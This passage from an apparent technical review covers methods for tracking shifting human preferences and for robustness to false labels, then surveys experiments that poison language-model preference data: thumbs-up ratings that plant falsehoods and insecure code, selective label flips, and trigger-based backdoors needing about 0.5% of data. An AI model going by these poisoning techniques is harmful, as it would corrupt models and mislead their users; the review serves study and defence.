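| Survey answers on global issues | Gradual, from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinions | Above 60% accuracy, against about 55% |
| UltraFeedback | Sudden, from one reward model to another | Up to about 20 points better for late, strong shifts; equal when 70% or fewer of the labels changed |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | Sudden, from helpfulness to safety | Better, with a margin that grew as the change came later |
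| Anthropic's harmlessness data | Gradual, between helpfulness and safety | More than 10 points better |
| UltraFeedback | None | Equal |

The large margins come from the weighting. When preferences reverse at step 81 of 100, setting γ = 0.95 gives the few up-to-date labels 65% of the total weight, so they outweigh the old ones. Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO, but this made no meaningful difference.

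The harmlessness tests overstate how well the method would work for an operator who does not know when preferences changed, because Son and colleagues used the time of the change to calculate γ. For a change at step 80, their formula gives γ = 0.77, a memory of about four steps. The other two datasets are better evidence because γ stayed at 0.95 regardless of when preferences changed. Accuracy on a simulated problem with eight parameters also stayed above 80% for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97, which suggests that γ need not be exact. This range includes the theoretically recommended value of about 0.94 for that problem.

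### The cost of forgetting

Discounting reduces the effective number of labels, which adds noise without any benefit if preferences have not changed. Suppose 10,000 labels are spread evenly over 100 steps. With γ = 0.95, their weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 3,900 labels, and its standard error is 1.6 times that of a plain average of all 10,000. With γ = 0.77, it is as precise as a plain average of about 770 labels, and the standard error is 3.6 times as large.

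NS-DPO nevertheless matched DPO on UltraFeedback without drift. The test set had only 500 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points, and a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed. Discounting old labels can also help an attacker, because a false label added today counts 13 times as much as one added 50 steps ago.

A sliding window is a simpler way to forget old labels. It weights all labels from the last *w* steps equally and ignores the rest. A window of 39 steps gives about the same precision as γ = 0.95. In the simulated problem, preferences moved during the middle third of the data and then settled. The best window was 33 steps, almost exactly the length of the settled period. Longer windows included conflicting labels, which lowered accuracy. A 10-step window was similar in accuracy to the best one but took longer to train. NS-DPO matched the best window's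 accuracy in fewer training steps and was less sensitive to the choice of γ than the window was to its length.

A learner that restarts discards everything it learned before a suspected change. If it detects the change promptly, it keeps every relevant label and no outdated ones, which neither a fixed window nor a fixed γ can do. But a false alarm makes it discard labels that are still relevant. ANACONDA reduces this risk by restarting only after it has ruled out every option. It gathers the evidence for this through replays, which show users weaker options.

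### Forgetting only what has changed

Windows, discounts and restarts discard old information about all of a rater's preferences at the same rate. But someone who starts to prefer detailed answers to short ones probably still wants accurate answers. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to discard only the outdated information.

PEARL leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate network to choose among responses for each user. The network predicts the user's rating of each response and adds a bonus when the prediction is uncertain. In standard methods of this kind, each new rating reduces the uncertainty about similar responses, and nothing raises it again. If the user's taste changes, such a network can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty and stop trying the responses that would correct them.

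PEARL raises its uncertainty again when a prediction misses by more than the user's recent average error. The increase is proportional to the squared error and applies only along the direction of the features that produced the error. Uncertainty is capped at its starting level. The size of the exploration bonus also depends on each user's recent errors, so the system experiments mostly on users it predicts badly. In theory, if only 5 of 128 feature directions have changed, uniform discounting has to add about 25 times as much total uncertainty as PEARL to achieve the same recovery.

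Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training on pairwise preferences, they reversed the ratings of some users, so that each affected user's favourite became the least liked. The system then learned from single ratings rather than comparisons. With half the users reversed, the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

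| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Restart when average error gets too high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Uniform discount, 0.999 per interaction | 0.614 |
| Always the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Uniform discount, 0.99 per interaction | 0.581 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updates after the change | 0.541 |

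Continuing to learn mattered more than the method of forgetting. When three quarters of the users had changed, a network without updates scored 0.480, worse than random choice at 0.537. When no users had changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and choosing the highest prediction scored 0.684, so PEARL's extra exploration lowered its score only slightly.

The case for selective forgetting is weaker than the table suggests. Every method trained its network on at most the 2,000 most recent observations, so even the version "without selective forgetting" discarded old ratings. The scores were also measured after ten passes through the same interactions, which a live system does not get. After one pass, with preferences reversed for half the users, PEARL led the method that always chooses the highest prediction by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. It trailed by 1.3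 points when a quarter of users were reversed and led by 4.7 when three quarters were.

Selective forgetting also brought almost no gain when the ratings changed gradually. PEARL scored 0.641 with it and 0.639 without it. PEARL was not designed for complete reversals, which affect only some users but reverse everything those users like, including accuracy. A better test would change one of a user's preferences and keep the rest the same.

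### Inferring the reward from recent choices

A reward model could also take a rater's recent choices as part of its input and infer the current reward without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on choices from many raters. They then gave it a few labelled pairs from a new rater and had it predict that rater's next choice.

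Sun and colleagues prove that, for a simplified one-layer transformer that combines the examples linearly, choices alone can leave a bias in these predictions even with unlimited examples. Doubling a reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the difference between the two options' vote shares only from 46 to 76 percentage points, and no single linear rule can undo this compression for every rater. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can recover the same kind of reward from enough varied choices, so Sun and colleagues go further than their proof when they call the limit fundamental to binary labels.

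Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard psychological model of decisions, the reward gap is

$$r_A - r_B = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

where a choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B. Doubling the reward gap now doubles the ratio, so a linear rule works. The averages have to come from several people who share the same reward.

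In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of rater from 69% to 88%, while accuracy on familiar kinds fell from 93% to 91%. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71% with 16 examples from each new group of participants, but only from 58% to 61% with four.

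These experiments test whether the model adapts to new people, but they don't test whether it adapts when a person's preferences change. To track changing preferences, an operator would have to supply only recent choices, which amounts to a very short sliding window. The model avoids retraining, but it still has to infer the current reward from a few noisy labels. Response times add another source of error, because a rater may be slow for reasons unrelated to preference, such as reading a long answer.

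### Real opinions, simulated change

None of these tests involves real drift. The survey answers, PRISM ratings and food choices come from real people, but the researchers created every change in preference. In a deployed system, the model's own answers may cause preferences to drift.

Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, describe a system that summarises shopping reviews for each user and updates its estimate of what that user cares about after every piece of feedback. They tested this adaptation with simulated feedback. In a separate study, people preferred summaries written for a particular shopping scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons, but the study did not track their preferences over time.

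Data for studying changing preferences are scarce. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compared five preference datasets and found that only PRISM combined lasting user identities, stated preferences, numerical ratings and several responses to the same prompt. After they removed prompts on which a user's ratings barely differed, about 5,000 interactions remained, or roughly three per user, which is too few to show whether any of these people changed their minds.

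## How much harm can a limited number of false labels do to an online learner?

A few false labels can do lasting damage if they come early. Many bandit algorithms save time by dropping options that seem to lose. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, warn that an adversary can make the best option look bad until the algorithm drops it. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, describe a simple elimination algorithm for pairwise comparisons with uncorrupted labels. It drops an option when its recorded win rate against some rival plus a safety margin falls below 50%. The margin shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

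Suppose the better of two options truly wins 60% of duels, but an adversary flips the label every time it wins. A learner that allows a 10% chance of error then eliminates the better option after 25 duels, and the adversary has to flip only about 15 labels. The learner offers the worse option for the rest of the run, losing 0.1 in win probability per round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds. Robust algorithms are designed to limit the loss that each false label can cause.

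### What the adversary sees

In *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) consider malicious users of recommendation and search systems. Their adversary sees the result of every possible duel in a round and changes some of them before the learner picks a pair. In a live system, only the pair shown on the screen gets a result, and *Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) objects that adversaries often lack this advance access.

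In the model of Di and colleagues, the adversary acts after the learner chooses which options to compare, as a dishonest rater does, so it can use its budget only on the duels it wants to spoil. Suppose it wants to discredit an option that the learner picks in 5% of rounds. Spoiling 100 of that option's duels uses up 100 rounds of its budget, compared with about 2,000 for an adversary that must act before the choice.

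*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) removes the limit on false labels and lets an adversary set all the preferences in every round. With K options and T rounds, the best possible regret against the Borda winner then grows as K^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is about 21,500 for ten options and a million rounds. But this regret is calculated from the adversary's preferences, so it doesn't show how well the learner serves honest users. To measure that, theorists need a true preference and a limit on the number of false labels.

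### The price of one flip

Early guarantees allowed each false label to add a lot of regret. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* introduced the adversary's budget C and gave a bound in which C multiplies the regret of a run without false labels. Gupta, Koren and Talwar replaced this multiplication with a separate added term. Agarwal and colleagues obtained an added term for duels, and Saha and Gaillard made it much smaller.

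The table uses the bounds as Di and colleagues list them, without constants or logarithmic factors. Its figures are for ten options, a million rounds, 100 false labels and a best option that wins 60% of its duels against each of the others. K is the number of options, and Δ is the best option's margin over 50%, here 0.1.

| Work | Problem | Regret grows as | Total | Added by each flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
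| *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* | Ordinary bandit | K^1.5 · C · √T | 3,160,000 | 31,600 |
| Gupta, Koren and Talwar | Ordinary bandit | √(KT) + KC | 4,200 | 10 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Dueling bandit | K²C/Δ + the sum of K²/Δ² over the other options | 190,000 | 1,000 |
| Saha and Gaillard | Dueling bandit | C + the sum of 1/Δ over the other options + √K | 190 | 1 |

The 2018 bound is larger than a million, the most the learner could lose, so it guarantees nothing here. The two dueling-bandit bounds barely depend on the number of rounds, but they get worse as the margin shrinks.

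Saha and Gaillard use two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm as opposing players, as Saha and Gupta did for changing preferences. They prove that the expected regret of the duels is the average of the two players' regrets, so guarantees for ordinary bandits also apply to duels. Each player's rewards depend on its opponent's changing picks, so they shift even when the raters' preferences are fixed. Saha and Gaillard therefore use an algorithm that performs well both with stable rewards and with rewards set by an adversary. It always gives every option some chance of selection, so later honest labels can correct early false ones.

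*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* proves that any algorithm with the best possible regret on uncorrupted data must incur additional regret proportional to the total corruption C when under attack, even if C is known in advance.

### How RCDB limits each label's pull

All four bounds in the table are for algorithms that learn about each option separately. Di and colleagues designed the robust contextual dueling bandit (RCDB) for large sets of responses, where each response's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features with unknown weights θ.

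For comparison *i*, let *z_i* be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let *o_i* be 1 if the recorded label favours the first response and 0 otherwise. RCDB estimates θ by solving

$$\lambda\theta + \sum_i w_i\left[\sigma(z_i^\top\theta) - o_i\right]z_i = 0$$

The bracket is the prediction error. If the current θ gives the first response a 90% chance of winning and it is labeled the winner, the error is −0.1. If an adversary flips the label, the error becomes 0.9. Each comparison pulls θ along its feature difference in proportion to this error, and the solution is where the pulls balance. The small constant λ keeps θ from becoming extreme when there is little data. With all weights *w_i* equal to 1, this is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

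A flip always changes the error by exactly 1, so it shifts the sum by *w_i z_i*. How far this moves the estimate depends on how much other evidence there is. If 1,000 honest labels already show how raters value brevity, one lie about brevity changes little. If no earlier comparison involved humour, one lie about humour can decide the estimate. RCDB measures this exposure with a matrix of past evidence:

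$$\Sigma_i = \lambda I + \kappa\sum_{j<i} w_j z_j z_j^\top, \qquad u_i = \sqrt{z_i^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}z_i}$$

The number *u_i* is the uncertainty about comparison *i*. It is large when past comparisons say little about the direction *z_i*. The constant κ depends on the logistic curve and comes up again below. RCDB then sets the weight to

$$w_i = \min\left(1, \frac{\eta}{u_i}\right)$$

With η = 0.1, a comparison with uncertainty 0.05 keeps its full weight, while one with uncertainty 1 gets a weight of 0.1. A single flip can therefore shift the estimate by at most η, relative to the evidence in its direction. Di and colleagues set η to √d/(C√κ), so all C flips together shift it by at most √(d/κ), which is about the size of the error caused by random variation in honest labels. The margin of error RCDB must allow for therefore stays roughly the same however large C is.

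RCDB gives less weight to labels about unfamiliar features, without trying to work out which labels are false. Honest labels about these features therefore lose as much weight as false ones, and the learner needs more comparisons before it can rely on what it has learned about them. The regret bound includes the effect of this slower learning.

To choose the next pair, RCDB looks for the two responses *a* and *b* with the highest value of

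$$\hat r(a) + \hat r(b) + \rho\,u(a,b)$$

The first two terms are the estimated rewards. The third is an exploration bonus, in which *u(a,b)* is the uncertainty about the difference between the responses and ρ is the margin of error for θ. A response paired with itself gets no bonus because the learner would gain no information from the comparison. As evidence accumulates, the bonus shrinks, and both picks move towards the best response.

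### A hundred flips or a thousand

Di and colleagues prove that RCDB's regret grows no faster than

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\kappa} + \frac{dC}{\kappa}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The proof starts from the fact that a round can cost at most 2ρ times the uncertainty about the chosen pair. Added up over the rounds with full weight, these costs give the first term. The rounds with reduced weight give the second.

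The second term of the guarantee is larger than the first when C exceeds √T. As the dataset grows, that threshold becomes a smaller share of the labels, falling from 1% (100 flips among 10,000 labels) to 0.1% (1,000 flips among a million).

An attacker who controls a fixed share of raters is a greater problem, because C then grows with the data. The next table assumes that 1% of labels are false.

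| Labels (T) | √T | False labels (C) | Bound per round, in units of d/κ | Same, with honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

Without false labels, a hundred times as much data cuts the bound on regret per round to a tenth. If 1% of labels are false, the bound never falls below 0.01, and total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

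A better algorithm could not remove this term in general. Di and colleagues prove this with a problem that has *d* responses, one of which wins 75% of its comparisons, while the others are evenly matched. Whenever the best response comes up, the adversary replaces the result with a coin toss, up to C times. Until then, every comparison looks like a coin toss. Each round involves only two responses, so after Cd/4 rounds at least half of the responses have appeared fewer than C times. If the best one is among them, the learner has no information about it and has lost a fixed amount in nearly every round. With *d* = 100 and C = 100, this phase lasts 2,500 rounds.

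### The cost of lopsided comparisons

The constant κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all possible reward gaps. Where the curve is flat, a label gives little information about the size of the gap. The slope is 0.25 for two responses with equal rewards but only 0.018 for a gap of 4. The factor 1/κ in the bound is about 10 if rewards range from −1 to 1, and about 57 if they range from −2 to 2.

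Di and colleagues also offer RCDB-S, a version that estimates the slope for each pair instead of assuming the smallest one. Once the learner has improved, it mostly compares two good responses, for which the slope is close to 0.25. If rewards range from −B to B, the first term of the bound becomes dB^1.5√T and no longer contains κ. The corruption term still contains κ and gains a factor of B, since an adversary can reserve its flips for lopsided pairs.

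The bound for RCDB-S also includes a start-up term of about d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ). With five features, rewards from −2 to 2 and no false labels, this term comes to 330,000, and the bound for RCDB-S falls below that for RCDB only after about 1.5 million rounds, so the improvement is useful only in very long runs.

### When nobody knows how many labels are false

RCDB needs C to set its weights, but an operator of a real system doesn't know C, so Di and colleagues replace it with a tolerance chosen in advance. If the number of flips stays within the tolerance, the bound holds with the tolerance in place of C. Otherwise, the bound no longer applies and regret may grow in proportion to T.

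A tolerance of √T only doubles the bound, because the second term then equals the first. But over a million rounds, a tolerance of 10,000 makes the bound 11 times as large as with zero tolerance, even if no labels are corrupted.

This trade-off is unavoidable when the adversary acts after the learner chooses. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He, Zhou and colleagues that no algorithm can have near-optimal regret on honest data and also keep regret from growing in proportion to T when C is of order √T or more. Not knowing C does less harm when the adversary acts before the choice. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm doesn't require C as an input, and a general method can convert algorithms that do into ones that don't.

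*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) shows the same trade-off in an older algorithm, which compares its current choice with a slightly altered one and moves towards the winner. Lowering a setting *s*, which lies between 0 and ¼, makes the alteration larger, so false labels distort the learning less. But for some rewards, regret on honest data over T rounds is at least of the order of T^(1−s). For a million rounds, T^(1−s) is about 32,000 when *s* = ¼ and 250,000 when *s* = 0.1.

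### Four simulated attacks

Di and colleagues compared RCDB with three algorithms that give all labels equal weight, MaxInP, CoLSTIM and MaxPairUCB, on a simulated problem with five features and 32 possible responses. Each run had T = 2,000 rounds and 45 flipped labels, or about √T, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

| Attack | What the adversary does until its flips run out | Result |
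|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Flips every label from the first round | RCDB had the lowest regret, followed by CoLSTIM |
| Random | Flips each label with a fixed probability | RCDB had the lowest regret, followed by CoLSTIM |
| Adversarial | Flips a label only when the truly better response won | Regret was much higher, but RCDB remained robust |
| Misleading | Makes one inferior response win all its comparisons | CoLSTIM suffered most, and RCDB remained robust |

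The adversarial attack is so harmful because some honest labels already favor the worse option. An adversary who flips every label corrects some of these errors. One who knows the true preferences can flip only the correct labels, so the learner sees only wrong labels at the start and the same 45 flips do more harm.

MaxPairUCB is the most informative comparison because it chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB and differs only in its weights. Di and colleagues tuned the three competing algorithms separately for each attack. RCDB used one setting throughout, but that setting was based on C, the true number of flips. In another test with the greedy attack, they raised C from 20 to 200, or 10% of the labels, and regret rose roughly linearly, as the theory predicts.

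### Steering the learner towards a chosen behaviour

An attacker may want the learner to adopt a particular behaviour, not just perform poorly. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack on an existing method, preference-to-reward (P2R). P2R compares each new sequence of actions with one fixed reference sequence, collects many labels for each comparison, and converts the new sequence's share of wins into a reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from these rewards.

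The attacker passes on honest answers about sequences that fit the target behaviour. For all other sequences, it makes up answers as if their reward were zero. The target behaviour then looks best to the learner, and as the learner adopts it, the attacker has to give false answers about fewer sequences.

Yang and colleagues tested this attack in a simulated 11-by-11 grid. Moving right earned an average reward of 0.8 and moving down earned 0.2, but the attacked learner came to move down almost everywhere. The number of attacked sequences grew more slowly than the total. They also proved a limit on the number of false answers the attack requires, but it has the same form as the number of comparisons P2R needs in total, so it doesn't establish that a small share of false answers is enough.

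Their defence, R-P2R, assumes that the attacker can flip at most C of the *m* answers about each sequence. This differs from RCDB's budget, which covers the whole run. R-P2R raises the average result *ō* to

$$\bar{o}' = \bar{o} + \frac{C}{C+m}(1-\bar{o})$$

With 100 possible flips among 1,000 answers, an average of 0.30 becomes 0.36, and 0.80 becomes 0.82. The order of the averages stays the same, but low averages rise most, so the learner retries sequences whose averages may have been lowered by false labels. Yang and colleagues prove that the learner finds nearly optimal behaviour if *m* is large enough, and that for large C the *m* required grows in proportion to C.

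In the simulation, the defended learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same percentage as an undefended learner that nobody attacked. But with the parameters that Yang and colleagues report, their formulas give about 8 trillion answers per sequence, of which the attacker could flip about 5 million, or one in 1.6 million. So few flips would hardly change the average even without a defence. The result supports the proof but doesn't show that the correction would help against an attacker who could flip a noticeable share of the labels.

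### When the worst outcomes matter most

Regret normally measures average performance, but a developer may care more about the worst responses. False labels do more damage when the goal is to improve those. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses conditional value at risk, which is the average reward among the worst share α of outcomes (the worst 5% when α = 0.05).

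They adapt RCDB's weights to a learner that tries one sequence of actions per episode and compares it once with a fixed reference. If the learner knows how its actions lead to outcomes, its regret over T episodes grows roughly as

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

With α = 1, this bound has the same form as RCDB's. With α = 0.05, the first term is 4.5 times as large and the second, the corruption term, is 20 times as large. The corruption term becomes the larger of the two at √(αT) flips, which is about 220 in a million episodes instead of 1,000. It grows faster because an outcome in the worst 5% counts 20 times as much as in an ordinary average, and an adversary can aim its flips at those outcomes.

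Ni and Lai simulated the four attacks from the RCDB experiments with α = 0.2, 20 flipped labels and 6,000 episodes. Their algorithm's average regret was between 2,600 and 2,700, compared with 5,370 to 5,500 for a version with equal weights and a wider margin of error. When the learner also had to learn how actions lead to outcomes, average regret was about 3,600 for their algorithm and 6,000 for the other version.

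A simpler learner that treated all labels as correct could do better than both. It explored less because its margin of error was narrow, and this reduced regret by more than the false labels increased it. But the margin was no longer reliable. With 60 flips, the true reward stayed within it for the whole run in eight trials out of ten, and with 80 flips it did so in none. Over a few thousand rounds, then, protection can add more regret than a mild attack would, but it gives the developer a guarantee against a severe one.

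### From five features to a language model

None of these experiments trained a language model, and the theoretical guarantees are much weaker at that scale. Suppose a reward model has 4,096 features in its last layer, a common size for a model with about 7 billion parameters, and rewards range from −1 to 1. The regret in each round is then at most 4. Even with no false labels and ignoring constant factors, RCDB's bound on average regret falls below this maximum only after about 95 million comparisons. False labels add dC/κ to the bound on total regret, or about 39,000 per flipped label. Real learners may do far better than the bound, but the bound gives no useful guarantee at this size.

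RCDB also needs to know the features in advance, but training a language model usually changes them, so an uncertainty calculated from earlier features may be wrong. Another difficulty is that RCDB must find the best pair among all possible responses. This is easy with 32 responses, but a language model developer could only search a small sample.

Linearity is easier to relax. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extends the same weighting to nonlinear rewards. A new data point counts as uncertain if functions that match on the past data can still differ on it. The eluder dimension replaces the number of features. It is the length of the longest sequence of points in which each is still uncertain after all the earlier ones. The regret again has a separate term proportional to the corruption. But the feedback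 consists of numerical rewards, not comparisons, and the eluder dimension can be very large. For quadratic functions of 4,096 features, it is on the order of 17 million.

All these bounds also assume one true preference that never changes. If response A's score starts one point above B's and later falls to one point below, A's chance of winning drops from 73% to 27%. Measured against the old preference, about 46% of the later labels on this pair count as false, although every rater is honest. Such a change would soon exceed any reasonable budget of false labels, and the algorithm would still be trying to learn a preference that nobody holds any more.

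Low regret doesn't rule out a backdoor. Regret is the total loss over all prompts, so a trigger that appears in 100 prompts out of a million can add at most 400 when rewards range from −1 to 1. By comparison, the first term alone of RCDB's regret bound is about 48,000 for five features. RCDB's weights would reduce the influence of each false label about an unfamiliar trigger, but if no honest rater ever sees the trigger, the false labels are the only evidence about it.

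## How has the preference data of language models been poisoned in experiments?

In experiments, a few hundred false examples have been enough to change what small language models prefer or write. The number an attacker needs depends on what they control. An ordinary user can only rate the model's answers. An annotator can deliberately mislabel pairs of responses, and someone who publishes a dataset can also write the prompts and responses. Some attackers may also be able to tamper with more than one stage of training.

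### Rating the model's own answers

Hilel and colleagues found that a chatbot user can poison a model's preference data with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, without editing the replies or seeing the training data. The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to state a falsehood some of the time, and gives a thumbs-up when it does. After the provider trains on these ratings, the model is more likely to pick the falsehood in a test that doesn't contain the attacker's instructions.

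The ratings aren't pairwise preferences, because each one concerns a single response. Hilel and colleagues trained on them with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which minimises

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \sigma\!\left(f\,\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - z(x)\right]\right)$$

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The logarithm measures how much more likely the response has become since the start of training, as in DPO. The reference level z(x) is the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one. A thumbs-up pushes the logarithm above this level and a thumbs-down pushes it below. KTO gives little influence to a rating that strongly contradicts what the model has learned, whereas DPO gives such labels extra influence. Hilel and colleagues think the attack may work with other training methods, but they tested only KTO.

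They used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and took the honest feedback from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often the model picked the false or insecure option of two.

| Attacker's aim | Training data | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, such as the existence of an animal called a wag | 2,000 examples, 10% poisoned | 5% | 51% or 65% |
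| False news about Apple, the S&P 500, interest rates and unemployment | 2,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned examples | 26.75% | 85% |
| The same false news | 10,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned examples | 32% | 73% |
| Code that skips a security check | 5,000 examples, 40% poisoned | 0–3% | 53% |

The result for the invented facts depended on how closely the attacker's prompts resembled the test questions. An attacker who could write the training examples directly reached 97%, so access only to ratings weakened the attack but did not prevent it. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack. But as described earlier, the model rarely repeated the invented facts when asked an open question.

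The paper is inconsistent about its baselines. It gives the initial score on invented facts as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another, probably because a percent sign was mistakenly added to the fraction 0.05. For false news it gives a general baseline of 34%, but 26.75% and 32% for the runs in the table. Those two are better comparisons because the models had the same clean training data as the poisoned ones. The paper also describes the insecure code data in two ways, as 5,000 examples with 40% poisoned in the text and as 2,000 with 10% poisoned in a figure caption. If the text is right, the attack took 2,000 poisoned examples, not the "few hundred" that Hilel and colleagues mention.

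Five times as much clean data reduced the rise in false news from 58 points to 41. Each setting covers 240 training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain such results. However, the clean examples were unrelated to the false headlines, and Zephyr had already trained on them. Real users would also ask about Apple, and some would give a false headline a thumbs-down. The experiment shows that unrelated honest feedback dilutes the poison only slightly, but it doesn't test honest feedback on the same subject.

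### Flipping labels on existing pairs

A dishonest annotator receives the prompts and responses from the developer and can falsify only the choice between responses. In *RLHFPoison*, an early demonstration of this attack, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset to make LLaMA-7B write longer answers, which cost users more when a provider charges by length. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than a clean one for 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the team chose which labels to flip at random from the pairs in which the longer response had lost.

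Careful selection also made the attack less noticeable. It raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, while the random flips raised it to 13.7%. According to *SAFER* (2025), later attacks manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of the labels.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, explain why an attacker can often get the same result by flipping fewer labels. If the reward is a weighted sum of *n* features, the labels affect the fitted reward only through *n* totals, one for each feature. When a dataset has far more comparisons than features, many sets of labels produce the same totals, and therefore the same reward. The attacker can look for the set that requires the fewest flips.

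They applied this idea to the RLHFPoison attack on three models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. With 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it cut the number of flips by 20% to 30%, from about 8,000 to between 5,600 and 6,400. With 73,907 comparisons from another dataset, it cut the number by 8% to 13%. It made no reduction on a small dataset with fewer comparisons than features.

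The smaller attack was sometimes less effective. On the Anthropic data, the increase in answer length was 19% to 51% smaller than with the larger attack. In theory, both attacks produce the same reward, but this assumes that the attacker can change each label's probability by any fraction and, in the main results, that the features stay fixed. In practice, a label is either flipped or not, and DPO changes the features during training. The attacker also needs to see the whole dataset and be able to change any label in it, whereas a single annotator judges only a small part.

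Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove conditions under which a given number of label flips cannot succeed. They analyse DPO for a log-linear model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Training stops when the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes with the model's parameters, is zero. Flipping a label adds the same vector to this gradient at every stage of training. To make training stop at a chosen target model, the attacker must find flips whose vectors cancel *g*, the gradient that the honest data would produce there.

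Each flip adds a vector of length at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. They need more if the vectors point in different directions. Let B be the length of the longest vector and μ the greatest similarity between the directions of any two, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for parallel. An exact attack with K flips is then impossible if

$$\|g\|^2 > B^2\left[K + \mu K(K-1)\right]$$

Suppose that *g* is ten times as long as the longest vector. The condition then requires an attack to use at least 10 flips if μ = 1, 21 if μ = 0.2, and 100 if μ = 0. A dataset whose pairs differ in many unrelated ways is therefore harder to attack. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that an attack exists, and finding one is computationally hard in general.

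In their experiments, Yang, Xu and Lai first chose which comparisons to flip, then used those flips to define the target. In one test on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes, two algorithms found all seven flips. The attacked model ended up about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. This shows that the algorithms can recover a known attack, but a real attacker would start with a desired behaviour and wouldn't know whether any set of flips could produce it.

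Making a model harmful in general requires flipping many labels. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reversed labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data without changing the prompts. They had to flip 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence on training, to do as much damage as flipping a random 50%, because most of the remaining labels still favored harmless responses.

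### Editing prompts and adding whole examples

An attacker who can also edit prompts can plant a backdoor, which requires poisoning much less data. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite earlier work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who added a trigger to some prompts and reversed the labels on the responses. A model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, then gave harmful answers when a prompt contained the trigger. The attack required poisoning about 4% of the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues report similar damage with DPO after poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 of 42,537 examples.

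The drop from 4% to 0.5% isn't a fair comparison of PPO and DPO, because the attackers also chose their examples differently. The next table gives GPT-4's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts with the trigger were after five passes through the data with DPO.

| Share of data poisoned | Examples chosen at random | Examples chosen for influence |
|---|---|---|
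| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

DPO also needed about 4% of the data to be poisoned at random to reach the level that selected examples reached at 0.5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues selected those examples by first training a copy of the victim model on the clean data. An attacker without access to the victim model would have to select them using a different model. That would often fail, since the most influential examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, though Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

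DPO was also easier to poison with a lower β, which lets training move the model further from its starting point. In Yang, Xu and Lai's bound, a lower β raises the minimum number of flips for a given *g*. The two findings are compatible because changing β also changes *g*.

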